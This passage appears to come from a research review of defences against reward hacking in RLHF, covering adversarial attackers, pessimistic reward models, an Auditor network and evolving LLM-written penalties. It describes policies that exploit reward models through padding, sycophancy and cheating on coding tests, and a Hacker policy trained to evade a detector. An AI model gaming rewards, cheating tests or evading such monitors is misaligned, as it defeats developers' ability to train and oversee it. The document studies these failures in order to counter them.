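The revised rubrics were still poor at telling strong answers apart. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, counting ties as errors, they agreed with GPT-4.1 49.2% of the time after revision with four great pairs and 47.9% after revision with four diverse pairs, up from 40.3% before revision. The diverse pairs produced the better policy despite slightly lower accuracy on this test, so something else must have contributed to their advantage.

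Great answers did not help an ordinary reward model in the same way. A policy trained against a reward model built only on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when the answers came from the base model. The team suspects that an ordinary reward model learns superficial features of Gemini's answers, which explicit criteria can leave out. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics through an adversarial process before policy training, and presents this as a complement to methods such as rubric dropout.

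### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

Comparing great answers doesn't reveal bad answers with high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for those directly by training a separate attacker policy with reinforcement learning. The attacker earns

$$R_{\text{target}}(x,y) - \lambda\,R_{\text{comparison}}(x,y)$$

as long as the target reward model scores the response above the average for that prompt. The team tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so most of the attacker's reward comes from low scores under the comparison model. They kept a response only if the gap between the two models was unusually large.

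Nobody checks these responses before they enter the training data. Bukharin and colleagues assume that such strong disagreement means a response is bad, and they tested this with a gold reward model. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold model's scores among the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures but a poor guide to quality in general.

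The attacks also worked on large published reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation.

To repair the reward model, the team added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, each with an ordinary response marked as chosen and an attack marked as rejected. They retrained the model from scratch and repeated the process once. With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the best quality improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality declined later and by less. The method took about three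 times as much computation.

The attacker looks for more extreme failures than ordinary training produces. For every prompt in the gold-model test, it found responses that the target scored above average but the gold model placed in the bottom 5%. An ordinary over-optimised policy did this for 1.3% of the prompts, and many of its responses were still good apart from quirks such as heavy formatting.

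The search also misses any response that both reward models overrate. If both were trained on the same preference pairs, and those pairs favour longer responses, both will probably overrate padding, so the attacker will get no reward for producing it.

A cheaper source of bad examples is damaged text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, swap characters and words, replace tokens that raise the score, and insert unrelated sentences. If $\tilde y$ is the damaged copy of $y$, training adds a penalty proportional to

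$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

so the reward model loses nothing unless it scores the damaged copy higher. The method needs no human check, because a random edit rarely improves a response. The team combined these edits with small changes to the model's numerical representation of the text.

Training reduced how often attacks that edited characters and words could make a rejected response outscore the chosen one, from 93.3% to 62.7%, and the attacks needed nearly three times as many edits. Policies trained against the new reward model drifted less than ordinary policies. A language-model judge preferred their answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary policies' answers in 42.6%. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These gains are modest, and without a gold signal during training we can't tell whether the decline from over-optimisation came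 later.

### Lowering scores that the data don't support

Instead of looking for bad responses, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower the reward model's highest scores unless the preference data justify them. Their method, PET, repeatedly draws 64 responses, picks the one with the highest score, and trains the reward model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }64}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + w\,\mathcal{L}_R(r)$$

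where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual loss on preference pairs and $w$ is its weight. Nobody judges whether the selected response is bad. If the pairs support its high score, lowering the score increases the loss, and if they don't, the score can fall freely.

The team trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and measured win rates against human summaries:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
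|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but training against the pessimistic one did not. The best results with the two models were nearly equal, so pessimism mainly replaced the KL penalty. In direct comparisons with six other methods, the policy trained against the pessimistic model without the penalty won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

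The accompanying theorem doesn't guarantee this success. It shows that best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover, provided the model can represent the true reward. Sampling 64 responses gives a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the reference policy, while the policy in the experiment had moved 114 nats. Xu and colleagues also compare only finished policies, so performance might still have declined in a longer run.

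### Discounting suspicious scores

Hard negatives can also be used to train a separate detector, leaving the reward model unchanged. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a policy called the Hacker is rewarded for getting high scores from the reward model and for avoiding detection by a small network called the Auditor. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal representation of a response as input and estimates the probability $A$ that the response's quality is genuine.

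The Auditor's bad examples come from the Hacker. An automatic filter selects responses that score higher than the response people preferred, but whose representation differs from the rejected response in an unusual direction. After this stage, the Auditor stays fixed, and a new policy trains on the reward $R\cdot A^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma=2$, a genuine response with $A=0.89$ keeps 79% of its score, and an exploit with $A=0.21$ keeps 4%. (The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.)

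Beigi and colleagues also used the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model in the ordinary way. For Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how often the policy gave in to a user's mistaken objection, how helpful it was, and how often it cheated on coding tests:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
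| Attacks found through disagreement | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

A further comparison varied only the negatives used to train the Auditor. Sycophancy was 49.2% with random negatives, 40.3% with all the Hacker's responses, and 36.4% with filtered ones. Hard negatives clearly helped here, and most of the benefit came from searching for exploits rather than filtering them.

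The paper attributes the Auditor's advantage over retraining to its "continuous, real-time gating", arguing that a policy can eventually get around a reward model that developers repair only once. But the Auditor is also fixed while the policy trains, so a policy might get around it too. The advantage seems more likely to come from the Auditor's long contest with the Hacker and its access to information that the final score discards. Even with the Auditor, the policy cheated on tests nearly five times as often as before training.

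### Adding penalties as the policy changes

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that keeps updating the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every training response and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each active penalty that applies. A penalty lapses once the policy stops triggering it.

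The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Single pairs of responses may not reveal this kind of fault, because one reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless.

| Task and benchmark | Reward model alone: peak | Reward model alone: late average | Dynalize: peak | Dynalize: late average |
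|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize raised the peak and made the later decline smaller. GLM 5.2 was also the main judge for MindEval, so its scores might have favoured a policy trained with its own penalties, but a different judge, Kimi K3, gave the same ranking. The method can't prevent a fault from appearing, because it needs examples in the policy's responses before it can write a penalty. It also depends on a language model recognising the fault as undesirable.

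*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human demonstrations for a similar purpose. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's responses from human ones, and its output forms part of the reward. The paper suggests that once an exploit becomes common, this network learns to recognise it as a sign that the policy wrote the response, but doesn't claim that the method always prevents exploitation.

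### Why a repaired reward model can still fail

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model could make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 pairs from counselling responses. In each pair, the chosen response triggered no penalty and the rejected response triggered at least one. They trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 pairs, then trained a new policy against it. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. When they ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it found mostly different faults from those in the earlier run.

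How the pairs were selected may have contributed to this result. Each chosen response had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. If that model overrated responses with a fault that no penalty covered yet, those responses could enter the new data as good examples. The experiment shows that one round of this repair was not enough, but it doesn't rule out better results with independent labels. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated RLHF experiments, a gold model labelled each round's new pairs, and later reward models did become harder to exploit.

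Using disagreement between models instead of a human check can also produce wrong labels. Suppose the target model gives a high score to a valid proof by remainders, but the comparison model gives it a low score because its training data contained few such proofs. The method would treat the proof as an attack and teach the target to reject similar valid proofs. When people checked attacks on the largest Nemotron model, they judged 79% of them worse than the alternative. At that rate, about 210 of 1,000 new pairs would have labels that people didn't support. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, which they attribute to the attacks being too similar. Similar attacks could also make labelling errors more harmful, because the errors would tend to push the reward model in the same direction.

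Training against one exploit often doesn't protect against others. Tamber and colleagues found that training on gradient-guided token swaps cut the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%, but barely changed the success rate of inserted sentences (2.33% to 2.04%). Training on inserted sentences cut their success rate to 0.03%. Similarly, an Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, but detection was much closer to chance when it was trained on either of these and applied to cheating on tests, or the reverse.

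Ordinary accuracy tests don't show whether a repair has worked. The reward model of Bukharin and colleagues gained less than one percentage point on RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, yet policies could be trained against it for much longer. The retrained counselling model also barely improved, from 78.5% to 78.6% on held-out pairs, and a new policy still exploited it. To test a repair, developers have to train a new policy against the reward model and check the policy's responses with a gold signal that wasn't used in the repair.
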